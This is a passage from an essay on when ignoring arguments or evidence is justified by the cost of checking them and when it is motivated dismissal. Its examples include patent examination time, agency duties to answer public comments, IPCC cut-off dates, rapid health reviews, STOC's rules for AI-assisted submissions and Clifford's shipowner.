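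She could also ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance he gave a healthy man of 56 of dying within the day. But small risks can add up. If 1,000 factories each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident this year, and each manager ignores it, there is nearly a 5 per cent chance of at least one accident. As with small pieces of counter-evidence, the result depends on whether she considers the risks separately or together.

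Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that no theory avoids every difficulty of this kind. Swapping a certain benefit for a vastly larger one that is 1 per cent less likely looks like an improvement, and so does each further swap of the same kind. After 2,000 swaps, the probability of receiving the benefit is about two in a billion. A person must prefer this gamble to the certain benefit, refuse at some step to accept a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger benefit, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

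A reader deciding what to check doesn't have to settle all this, because Karnofsky's reply is enough for most of the claims she receives. In those cases, the claimant chose the number and would have chosen a large one whether or not it was true. The reply doesn't justify ignoring every small chance of a disaster. Astronomers estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from craters and sky surveys, so their figures don't depend on the word of anyone asking for money.

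### Making the claimant pay

A reader can ask claimants to do more of the filtering themselves. A flat charge discourages sound and unsound claims equally and is hardest on the poor. It is better to require something that costs more for people with unsound claims, such as a deposit that she returns if the claim proves sound. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of his claim expects to lose a tenth of the deposit, while someone who is 10 per cent sure expects to lose nine-tenths. This method works less well on cranks, who are often very sure of their unsound claims.

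STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying several requirements for its 2027 edition. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The programme committee expects too many submissions to discuss properly, a larger number of mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Submissions to SODA, another theory conference, have already risen by 50 per cent in a year, and those to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, have risen from 20,000 to 60,000.

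Each author may now submit at most five papers to STOC. Papers are public and must name their authors, which should discourage rushed submissions. At least one author must also record a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and forbid AI-generated presentations, and a paper without a video by the deadline counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

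The video rightly puts most of the work on authors who don't understand their proofs. They might need weeks to prepare a talk, while an author who understands her proof might need an afternoon. But the video tests only whether an author understands the paper, so a correct solution to an important problem could be rejected because none of its listed authors can explain it. STOC can defend this, since one of its purposes is to bring researchers together to learn from each other's talks. A journal meant only to collect true theorems would have less reason to reject such a paper. It could instead ask for a proof that a computer can check in full, leaving reviewers to judge whether the theorem proved is the one the paper describes and whether it matters.

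The cap restrains only prolific authors, so three hundred people could each submit one generated paper without exceeding it. ICLR allows 20 papers from established authors but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. That rule better targets a flood of newcomers, though it also restricts a newcomer with two good papers.

Submissions rose despite the new rules. In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. (The committee's wording could also mean 800 for both combined, but it predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, which fits growth from 800 a year.) There might have been more without the rules, and any authors who missed the video deadline will have dropped out. Still, with only one reader per paper, 1,665 papers is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members.

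A conference can decide what to require of people who want its attention. A government agency that has invited comments on a draft regulation has much less freedom to do so, even when it receives thousands of nearly identical letters.

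## How public bodies with deadlines limit what they consider

An agency can't refuse comments it has invited, and a patent office can't turn away an application because it already has too many. But such bodies can still set deadlines and limit how long they spend on each submission and which points they answer. All these limits cause mistakes, so it matters who can get a mistake corrected and how much time and money that takes them.

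### Eighteen hours for a patent

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention for a fixed period. An examiner first has to check that the invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching earlier patents, publications and products (the prior art). Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reports that US examiners spent an average of eighteen hours on an application, including all correspondence with the applicant. They missed a lot, and courts that reached a final judgment on a patent's validity found 46 per cent of those patents invalid.

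Lemley argued that the Patent Office was nonetheless right not to examine applications much more closely, because few patents matter. He estimated that owners go to court over at most 2 per cent of patents, and that only about 5 per cent are litigated or licensed for royalties. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. Many companies want patents only to impress investors or to have something to trade if a rival sues.

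He then estimated that doubling the examination time to 36 hours would cost applicants $1.52 billion a year, for extra examiners and more of their own lawyers' time. He assumed that 10 per cent fewer patents would be issued. The country was spending $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing, so it would save $262 million, about a sixth of the extra cost. Even if the additional hours eliminated all the patents that courts would have found invalid, the saving would be only $1.21 billion.

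Bad patents also do harm outside court. An owner can demand slightly less than it would cost to fight him, and many companies will pay. Lemley estimated that longer examinations could save at most $443 million a year in such payments, again assuming 10 per cent fewer patents. The two savings together come to $705 million, less than half the cost of the longer examinations. But both should grow as examiners catch more bad patents. If they grow in proportion, they will cover the cost once the extra time removes about 22 per cent of patents. Lemley's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption of 10 per cent, which he thought generous.

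Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman measured the effect of time on patent examiners in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (2017). Each time an examiner is promoted, the hours allowed for an application fall by 10 to 15 per cent, and examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through a series of promotions rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, since the people who stay long enough to become senior may have been different from the start. After a promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them.

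The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Examiners near the top of the pay scale had a 29 per cent higher grant rate than those near the bottom, and Frakes and Wasserman calculated that doubling everyone's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Having less time per application may not explain the whole effect, because promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work. But the additional patents do look like mistakes. They fared worse in later US challenges and when compared with foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. Hurried examiners did not seem to wrongly reject more applications, since applicants were no more likely to appeal against their rejections.

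If examiners grant 60 to 65 per cent of applications, as Lemley reported, a fall of 19 points means about 30 per cent fewer patents. That is more than the 22 per cent needed, although the patents removed might be ones that nobody would have enforced. Frakes and Wasserman replied to Lemley in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019). According to Jotwell, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in application and litigation costs. Lemley had expected application costs to rise. On this evidence the Office should probably spend more than eighteen hours on each application, but Lemley's principle still holds. He pointed out that nobody would want examiners to spend a thousand hours on every application, which is how long a full trial on its validity might take.

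The evidence also shows that running out of time favors one side. A patent examiner has to give reasons for rejecting an application but not for allowing it, so the applicant wins if the examiner can't find a reason to reject in time. When Lemley wrote, applicants could also refile a rejected application as often as they liked. A body that can't finish its inquiry still decides the case by default, and it should choose the default that would do less harm if wrong.

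People can challenge a patent's validity in court, but this is slow and expensive. Lemley found that the final decision came on average 8.6 years after the patent was issued, and that the median cost of a trial and appeal was $1.5 million for each side. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), object that the owner and the challenger often have very unequal incentives. If a patent is worth $10 million to its owner and costs five competitors $2 million each, a competitor who defeats it saves only $2 million, and the other four benefit without paying for the lawsuit. Litigation is therefore a poor way to correct some of the most damaging patents. In 2011 Congress created cheaper ways to challenge a patent at the Patent Office.

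Lemley suggested two other changes that follow from his argument. Under the first, modelled on a Japanese system, inventors would register patents without examination and would have to request an examination before enforcing them. Examiners could then spend much longer on the few that mattered. He also wanted courts to weaken their presumption that issued patents are valid, which required challengers to prove invalidity by "clear and convincing evidence" even when they relied on prior art that the examiner had never seen. Eighteen hours of examination may be enough for most applications, but nobody should then treat the result as the outcome of a thorough investigation.

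### Which comments an agency must answer

US agencies usually publish a draft regulation, invite public comments, and then issue a final version. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider the comments, but doesn't mention answering them. Courts added that requirement, and the Supreme Court said in 2015 that agencies must "consider and respond to significant comments". *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts commonly call a comment significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies don't have to answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document.

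This rule saves officials from writing answers to insignificant comments, but someone still has to read each comment to find out whether it is significant. The rule's other advantage is that the people affected choose the issues. Levin contrasts it with a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2011 but that never became law. The bill would have made agencies discuss a fixed list of considerations for every regulation, including some that nobody cared about in that case.

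Courts can disagree about which comments are significant. One tax regulation concerned landowners who give up the right to develop their land so that it will be conserved for ever. It specified what should happen to the proceeds if conservation later became impossible and the right had to be sold. A conservancy warned the Treasury that this provision might discourage landowners from donating. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury had answered too briefly. Another held that the Treasury did not have to answer, because the comment expressed general concerns and did not explain how they applied to the provision.

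Another scholar, Daniel Deacon, suggests asking whether a comment might have changed the agency's mind. Levin thinks this test is too easy to meet, since almost any comment might have. He would ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to consider the comment. His test is better for an agency with limited time because it allows for how clearly the commenter wrote and how much else the officials had to read.

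A court can send a matter back to an agency that has not answered comments. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the Department of Energy to address three categories of comments on efficiency standards for commercial boilers. The department published a supplement with its answers, but the court found these inadequate too and struck down the standards in a second opinion by Judge Wilkins (2023).

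### One sentence among 112,000 comments

The Supreme Court divided over this duty in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered 23 states to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air in other states. It set the size of the reductions at the point where further spending would achieve much less. Legal challenges then halted the plan in 12 of the 23 states. Ohio, which was still covered, argued that the EPA should have explained why the same reductions would be cost-effective with fewer states taking part.

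According to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for Ohio and the other applicants. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that commenters had put the EPA on notice of the problem and the agency had avoided it. The EPA had said only that the plan would continue in whichever states remained. Justice Barrett replied in dissent that no one had raised the problem with the "reasonable specificity" the Clean Air Act requires. She also thought the EPA's documents contained an answer, because the agency had calculated costs from nationwide industry data and the number of states covered should therefore have made no difference.

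*Every Court Everywhere All at Once* (Lienke, 2025) traces the objection to one sentence in a forty-page letter, which was among more than 112,000 comments. The sentence said that if the EPA changed its decisions about the states' own plans, it would have to carry out "a new assessment and modeling of contribution". The letter didn't mention that the cost-effective level of reductions might change. Lienke sides with Barrett and compares the case with one from 2015, in which the appeals court in Washington refused to hear an argument because only two passages in a forty-page comment had touched on it. The agency in that case had received 280,189 comments.

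Barrett and Lienke seem right about this. Reading 112,000 comments for five minutes each would take over 9,000 hours, and five minutes is too short to work out what a vague sentence about modelling implies about costs. Gorsuch is more convincing when he holds that an agency should answer a serious objection even if it may turn out to be mistaken. The majority never decided whether losing 12 states would change the EPA's figures, and Ohio's lawyer conceded that it might not. But it is fair to require an answer only if the commenter has stated the objection clearly enough for a busy official to recognize it.

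The decision could also create a great deal of work. If an agency had to discuss every combination of parts that a court might leave in place, a regulation with ten parts would have 1,024 possible versions, and one with twenty would have more than a million. Lienke argues that the decision doesn't require this, and that the EPA's mistake was to assert without support that the plan would work in any combination of states. An agency may still decline to analyse the combinations if it explains why, and return to the question once it knows which parts a court has struck down.

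Under the Clean Air Act, a state can ask the EPA to reconsider a plan because of problems that appear after the comment period, and can go to court if the agency refuses. Ohio avoided that step by arguing that the flaw had been in the plan from the beginning.

### Copied comments and comments written by machines

Campaign groups often get thousands of people to send the same letter. In one case a computer tool reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). Removing duplicates loses little, because a public body's duty is to answer significant points, and ten thousand copies of one letter need only one answer. But the tool must keep any paragraph a sender has added, because it may contain the only new argument.

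AI can now write every letter differently. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that this will strain the tools agencies use to group comments with similar text, and slow the agencies down. Opponents of a regulation might want that delay. In 2025 an air quality agency in southern California received 20,000 comments against a proposal to encourage heat pumps, many more than usual. An article reposted on QOSHE, *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), reports that the agency doubted the comments were authentic, and that its own director got an email thanking him for opposing the proposal.

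Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). H.R. 9643 (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with labels identifying mass comments and agencies' policies on considering mass and computer-generated comments.

Labelling is the better of these ideas. Officials need to know whether real people sent the letters if they are counting how many people oppose a proposal, but not if they are looking for flaws in it. A screen that discarded everything written by AI would also discard sound objections, many of them from people who can't afford a lawyer to draft a comment. The White House account mentions that AI might help newcomers in this way.

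Agencies also use AI to sort the comments they receive. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the law professor Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. He says software now does this quickly and rather well. Jonathan Walter, of a civil rights group, fears that officials could just as easily tell the software to delete every comment that mentions race or gender. He was thinking of government staff who in 2025 had ChatGPT judge, in under 120 characters, whether research grants involved diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut.

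Officials could guard against this by reading a random sample of the comments the software sets aside. Suppose it sets aside 270,000 comments, and 5 per cent of them concern discrimination. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 of these, so officials would probably notice that the software was excluding them. A sample is much less useful for finding a rare objection. If none of the 300 contains a significant new point, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rest do, but that could still be almost 2,700 comments.

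Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute adds that a court has to decide whether an agency reasoned sensibly from the evidence, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the software reached its result. The legal blog Notice & Comment makes a similar point about agencies using AI to answer objections. An agency that does this might comply with the procedure but lose its benefit, which was that officials would think about the objections.

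### The last date for new science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, leaves out papers that arrive too late. For its sixth assessment, the volume on physical science could use only papers that a journal had accepted by 31 January 2021. The cutoffs for the volumes on the impacts of climate change and on reducing emissions were 1 September and 11 October 2021. Each volume came out about six months after its cutoff.

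In Raz's terms, the date gives the authors an exclusionary reason, which bars them from relying on a late paper however good it is, and this lets them finish the report. The physical science volume cites more than 14,000 papers, and reviewers sent over 78,000 comments on its drafts. If authors could add papers until the last day, reviewers could not check how the authors had used them, and each important addition might require changes in several chapters.

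Because of the cutoff, the assessment is already slightly out of date when it is published, and people use it for years afterward. Someone consulting the physical science volume in 2026 is reading a summary of what scientists had published by early 2021. The rule applies equally to reassuring and alarming papers, but if newer studies mostly point one way, leaving them out skews the conclusions the other way.

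The IPCC's reliance on published research limited its 2007 projection of sea-level rise. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but said this did not include the full effects of changes in the flow of ice sheets, because "a basis in published literature is lacking". By 2013 scientists had published more on the subject, and the IPCC's next assessment gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres, for slightly different scenarios and dates. Readers who noticed the warning in 2007 could allow for what was missing, unlike those who took 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

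A paper that misses the IPCC's cut-off date normally has to wait for the next assessment or special report. The IPCC has had a procedure for correcting errors since 2011, but it covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. It expressly excludes knowledge that became available after the cut-off date. This exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise every new study would be grounds for rewriting the report, but it leaves no quick way to deal with a discovery that overturns a major conclusion.

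In the current, seventh cycle, governments have argued about the timetable that determines these dates, and they failed to agree at a series of meetings in 2024 and 2025. Many wanted the three main volumes ready for the 2028 global stocktake, in which countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that a faster schedule would leave too little time, particularly for researchers and officials in developing countries. An assessment that arrives after the stocktake can't inform it, but an early cut-off excludes more research from places where scientists take longer to publish. A government that wanted the stocktake to go ahead without a new assessment could give the same reason for delay, so the objection has to be judged on how much research a faster schedule would exclude.

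### Quick reviews of health evidence

Before recommending a treatment, health agencies often commission a systematic review, which tries to find every relevant study, judges its quality and combines the results. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that such reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. A rapid review takes a few weeks or months because reviewers leave out some steps. They may search one database instead of several, ignore older or smaller studies, or have one person instead of two decide which studies to include.

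Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, measured how some of these shortcuts would have changed the results of 2,512 completed reviews. They removed the studies each shortcut would have missed and recalculated the estimated effect of the treatment. Searching only PubMed, a large free database, changed the estimates least. It shifted them by 5 per cent or more in 19 per cent of the reviews, and by 20 per cent or more in about 10 per cent.

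Other shortcuts, such as excluding small trials or using only the largest one, could do far more damage. Depending on the shortcut, between 4 and 45 per cent of the reviews lost all their data. Between 6.5 and 38.6 per cent changed in statistical significance, the conventional test of whether a result might be due to chance, and most often a significant result stopped being significant. Marshall and colleagues found no evidence that any shortcut consistently made treatments look better or worse. This counts in favour of the shortcuts because, although an agency that uses many rapid reviews will make more mistakes, it should not be biased towards approving or rejecting treatments.

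A changed estimate doesn't always change the advice. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2018) repeated the searches for 60 reviews using shorter methods and checked whether the conclusions would have been different. They judged some of the shorter searches acceptable for anyone willing to tolerate less certainty and a small risk of reaching the opposite conclusion. Having only one person screen studies is harder to justify. In an experiment by Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), single reviewers screening abstracts missed 13 percent of relevant studies.

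The delay can easily matter more than these errors. Suppose a health service gains 1 unit of benefit for every month it recommends the better of two treatments, and nothing while it recommends the worse one or neither. A full review takes 16 months and identifies the better treatment 95 per cent of the time, while a rapid review takes 2 months and does so 90 per cent of the time.

| Policy over three years | Expected benefit | If a wrong recommendation costs 1 a month |
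|---|---|---|
| Wait for the full review | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Use the rapid review only | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Use the rapid review until the full one is ready | 31.6 | 29.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from acting fourteen months earlier. The full review is still worth doing afterwards if it costs less than the 1 or 2 units it adds. A service that did only the rapid review should at least say which steps it left out, so that others know where to look for missing studies. Waiting makes more sense if the decision can't be reversed, or if patients already have a good treatment in the meantime. Marshall and colleagues recommend full reviews for clinical guidelines and regulatory decisions.

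### Notice, neutrality and appeal

These limits differ from an arbitrary refusal to listen mainly because officials announce them beforehand, apply them regardless of which conclusion an argument supports, and let people ask someone else to correct a mistake.

Advance notice helps people comply, but it also restrains officials. The IPCC sets its cut-off before anyone knows what the last papers will find, so it can't choose a date that shuts out a particular result. For the same reason, careful reviewers register their search methods before they see the studies. The test for significant comments offers less protection because, although everybody knows it in advance, officials apply it after reading the comment and seeing how awkward it would be to answer.

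A neutrally worded rule can also favor one side. Patent examiners have limited time for every application, and as a result they grant applicants more patents. To judge whether its rule is fair, an agency therefore has to check which side its errors favor, as Frakes and Wasserman did, as well as how the rule is worded. Announcing a rule doesn't make it fair either, since an agency could openly declare that it would ignore comments about discrimination.

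Appeals matter more for public bodies because a company can't choose a different regulator, whereas an author whose paper STOC rejects can send it to another conference. Appeals also show how often a rule fails. Researchers could judge the work of hurried examiners partly because patent owners, challengers and rejected applicants had left a record of disputes. An office that allowed no challenges and kept no record of what it refused to consider could not discover that eighteen hours was too little time.

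### Who can afford to file well

The main objection to such rules is that they favor people who have money. A company can pay specialists to watch for draft regulations, submit a clear and detailed comment before the deadline, and sue if the agency doesn't answer it. A family living near the factory may hear about the regulation only after the comment period has closed. Jonathan Weinberg, whose work Levin discusses, argues that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants, and that the process can't give everyone an equal voice.

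Wealthy groups can also exploit the duty to answer. Levin cites Wendy Wagner's argument that they can flood an agency with comments to gain a strategic advantage. Detailed objections can take much longer to answer than to write, so the agency may weaken the regulation to avoid answering them, or finish it years late. At the Patent Office, an applicant who could afford to keep refiling could similarly outlast an examiner who was rewarded for closing cases.

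The same problem arises with scientific evidence. Researchers with good funding and easy access to journals are more likely to publish before an IPCC cut-off. A rapid review that keeps only large trials will favour treatments whose owners could pay for them, even if the reviewers don't intend to. Marshall and colleagues found that the shortcuts didn't shift results in a consistent direction, which is some reassurance, but they looked at the estimated effects of treatments that someone had already tested, so their finding can't be used to identify treatments that never had a trial.

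The objection is a good reason to change the rules, but not to abandon them. Without deadlines or a duty to answer, officials would still have to decide whom to hear, and people with contacts in the agency would have an even greater advantage. A duty to answer significant points at least gives a resident who sends a two-page letter the same legal claim to an answer as a trade association that sends a long submission. In practice, the resident also needs someone to enforce that claim. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the decisive sentence came from a coalition's forty-page letter, and a state's lawyers took the case to the Supreme Court.

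Agencies can reduce the advantage without examining everything. They can publish a short, plain-language summary of a proposal, as US law has required since 2023, and ask commenters to list their main points on the first page, which would help officials as well as readers without a lawyer. They can make it easy to ask for reconsideration, and use some of the time their rules save to seek out people who are likely to be affected and haven't written. If a regulation would affect 50 factories and 200,000 neighbours, and all the detailed comments come from the factories, an official can tell without reading further that she has probably heard only one side.

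## Telling a cost-based policy from motivated dismissal

An official who realizes that she has heard only from the factories may still decide not to seek other views. She may have run out of time, or she may like what the factories told her. Her decision looks the same to others either way, and she may not know the reason herself.

In motivated dismissal, someone ignores an argument because its conclusion is unwelcome. A person can be glad to skip an argument without that being her reason for skipping it. If she has half an hour and checking the argument would take a month, she will leave it unread whatever its conclusion. Her dismissal is motivated only if she would have examined the argument had its conclusion been welcome. This comparison must hold everything else fixed, including how long the argument would take to check and how much depends on it.

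Someone who says she had no time to check an argument may not be lying, even if she wanted to dismiss it. Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate reason in the way they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion reason in the way they think most likely to produce it. For the second group, being too busy is a convenient reason to dismiss an argument they don't like.

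Wanting a particular conclusion can also be harmless. Kelly mentions Robert Nozick, who openly said that he wanted to find flaws in the arguments against knowledge and free will because it mattered to him to conclude that people have both. As with Cebes, any real flaw he found would be a good reason to reject an argument. But finding a flaw requires examining the argument, so someone who ignores it has no such reason to offer.

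### The shipowner and the newspaper

Clifford's best-known example is a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. This makes him unhappy, and he thinks perhaps he should have it overhauled and refitted, at great expense. Instead he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions of the builders. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe. When it sinks in mid-ocean, he collects the insurance.

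Checking the doubts about his ship and acting on them are separate expenses for the shipowner. Paying a surveyor to examine the hull is a vetting cost because it buys information, while new timbers are an expense he would face only if the doubts turned out to be right. He would be confusing the two if he refused a survey on the grounds that no owner has the time and money to overhaul a ship whenever somebody voices a doubt. If he avoids the survey because it might commit him to the repairs, he is ignoring the doubts because of what they imply.

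The calculation also depends on whose losses the shipowner counts. Suppose a survey would reliably reveal a fatal defect in time, and losing the ship and her passengers would be 10,000 times as bad as paying for the survey. The survey is then worth making if the chance of such a defect is above 1 in 10,000. But the insurance covers the owner, so if he counts only his own money, the survey is never worth making. He could reach that conclusion with no wish to deceive himself and still do something terrible. An honest appeal to cost is therefore not enough to justify skipping the survey when he saves the money and other people risk their lives.

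The change in the belief of Clifford's shipowner shows that his dismissal was motivated. He already knew about the ship's earlier voyages and storms while he was still worried, so he learned nothing that could justify his new confidence. Clifford adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, so the outcome can't settle whether a dismissal was motivated.

The friend who feared that a newspaper's fallacies would turn Peirce against free trade could also have argued that the newspaper wasn't worth Peirce's time. Peirce was no economist, so checking its arguments would have taken him far longer than reading them. If fallacies persuaded him as easily as sound arguments did, reading it was a waste of time. But the same was true of newspapers that supported free trade, and the friend didn't warn him about those. And if Peirce couldn't judge arguments about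 trade, he had little reason of his own to be sure that free trade was right.

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief*, called this way of keeping one's beliefs the method of tenacity. He compared a man who uses it to an ostrich that buries its head in the sand and feels safe. Peirce didn't criticize the man for this, since he gains great peace of mind and doesn't claim to be rational. But he objected that the method fails in practice, because the man will meet people who think differently, and in some saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his. Clifford was much harsher. He wrote that a man who purposely avoids books and company that question his beliefs lives "one long sin against mankind". The shipowner is a good reason to side with Clifford, because his refusal to question his beliefs endangered other people.

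### Swapping the conclusion

Someone who decides which arguments to check based on cost should treat two arguments alike if they are equally long, equally likely to be sound and equally important, even if she would welcome only one of the conclusions. The chairman who let his allies run over time but enforced the limit on opponents fails this test.

A record of many decisions can provide stronger evidence of motivated dismissal than a single meeting. Suppose a committee leaves unread 30 of 40 submissions that oppose its plans and 15 of 40 that support them, all of similar length. If it were ignoring both kinds at the same rate, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The opposing submissions might still be worse. To check, the committee could have a clerk hide the conclusions and ask a member to choose which submissions to read based only on their methods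 and evidence.

A high prior credence can also look like bias. Suppose two officials each have a memo arguing for policy B, and an analyst who could check it with 95 per cent accuracy. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. The first official has a credence of 0.8 that policy A is better, so the check is worth 15 to her. The second has a credence of 0.99 and would still choose A if the analyst's report favoured B, so the check is worth nothing to her. If it costs 5, the first official should order it and the second shouldn't. A supporter of B who calls the second official biased for declining the check may therefore be mistaken.

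One could test this by looking at how she treats arguments for conclusions she finds equally improbable but would love to believe, such as a consultant's claim that her department could halve its costs overnight. If she reads those carefully, improbability isn't her reason for skipping the memo. The test doesn't show how she became 99 per cent sure, though, and her confidence may itself be the result of skipping memos for years.

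Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran the best-known experiments on this kind of unequal treatment in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of them. People put a drop of saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate.

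Much of this could be reasonable. Suppose 5 per cent of people have the deficiency and the strip is right 80 per cent of the time. A bad result then has an 83 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for a good result. Someone who gets a bad result therefore has a far better reason to test again, even if she doesn't care which result is true.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. People judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning, and could stop whenever they reached a firm conclusion. According to Decision Science News, those who liked him kept turning cards, looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him soon stopped. Turning a card took the same effort in both groups, and disliking a student is poor evidence that he is stupid.

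### Changing the price or the stakes

Someone who ignores arguments because of the time and effort needed to check them should examine an argument more closely when checking it becomes easier or when more depends on it. Experiments on time pressure show this pattern in people who have no reason to prefer one conclusion.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, an early version of their 1988 article, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) first used a computer simulation to compare ten rules for choosing among options. The most careful rule weights every payoff by its probability and adds up the results. A quicker one starts with the most probable outcome, eliminates every option whose payoff for that outcome is too low, and then moves on to the next outcome. They scored accuracy from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for the careful rule with unlimited time. Under a severe time limit,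 the careful rule averaged about 0.23 and the elimination rule 0.56. With the careful rule, time ran out before some of the options had been considered at all.

They then had students choose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The computer hid every payoff and probability behind a box, which a student opened by moving the mouse over it. Sixteen students made half of their choices with a 15-second limit, and another ten had a 25-second limit. In pilot studies, students without a limit had taken about 50 seconds.

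| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the most probable outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, students mainly worked faster and opened fewer boxes. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated more on the most probable outcome and showed signs of changing their method, comparing all the gambles on one outcome before going on to the next. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then become more selective, and only then change how they decide. The 15-second limit reduced overall accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, but by the second half of the session students did about as well with the limit as without it.

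The groups were small, and the evidence for the change of method was marginal. But Pachur (2022) cites several later studies in which people under time pressure also relied more on rules that don't trade off an option's good and bad points. *When time is money* extends the simulations to decisions in which every moment of delay reduces the payoff. A rule that starts with the most important feature again does very well.

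These students gave up the less important information first. Someone who ignores arguments because they are unwelcome may ignore the most important ones first, because the most important objections to a plan are often the most unpleasant. Higher stakes can also make such a person less willing to check. If the shipowner's vessel carries 400 emigrants instead of 40, he has ten times as much reason to order a survey, but the thought that the ship is unsafe is also more horrible.

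This test can mislead in both directions. If a check is worth ten minutes of someone's time and the time it takes falls from twenty minutes to twelve, she still won't make it if she goes by cost, though she may seem unwilling to check under any conditions. She may also be right not to respond when an author merely asserts that the stakes are enormous. And people who dismiss an argument because they dislike its conclusion respond to changes in cost too. Comparing the most time someone will spend on welcome and unwelcome arguments is more informative. If she will spend an hour on a welcome argument but only ten minutes on an equally promising unwelcome one, her dislike of the conclusion accounts for the fifty-minute difference.

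Time pressure can also create a motive, the desire for an answer, whatever it is. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski distinguished this from wanting a particular answer. Molden calls these nondirectional and directional outcomes. A juror who wants to go home on a Friday evening wants any verdict, while the defendant's brother wants an acquittal. In experiments Kruglanski and Tallie Freund published in 1983, people under time pressure relied more on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and people who expected others to evaluate their judgments relied on them less.

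Once a juror who only wants an answer has settled on "guilty", she will resist arguments for innocence because they would keep her in the room. She then looks like someone who wants a conviction, though she would have resisted arguments for guilt if she had first settled on "innocent". Before she makes up her mind, however, she is pleased to hear a strong argument for either side, while the defendant's brother welcomes only arguments for innocence.

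### Refusing a free answer

The clearest test is to remove the stated reason for ignoring the argument and see whether the person still ignores it. Suppose a trustworthy colleague has read the memo and offers the official a one-sentence verdict. If lack of time was her only reason for not reading it, she should accept the offer. Similarly, a neutral economist could have offered Peirce a short summary of the best case against free trade, with the fallacies removed. If Peirce's friend had objected to that too, the friend wasn't worried about fallacies.

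Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), offered people free information about how their choices would affect someone else. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (2022). In the basic version, a person chooses either $6 for herself and $1 for another participant, or $5 for each of them. In the hidden version, she still chooses between $6 and $5 for herself, but she doesn't know which option gives the other participant $5 and which gives him $1 unless she clicks a button to find out.

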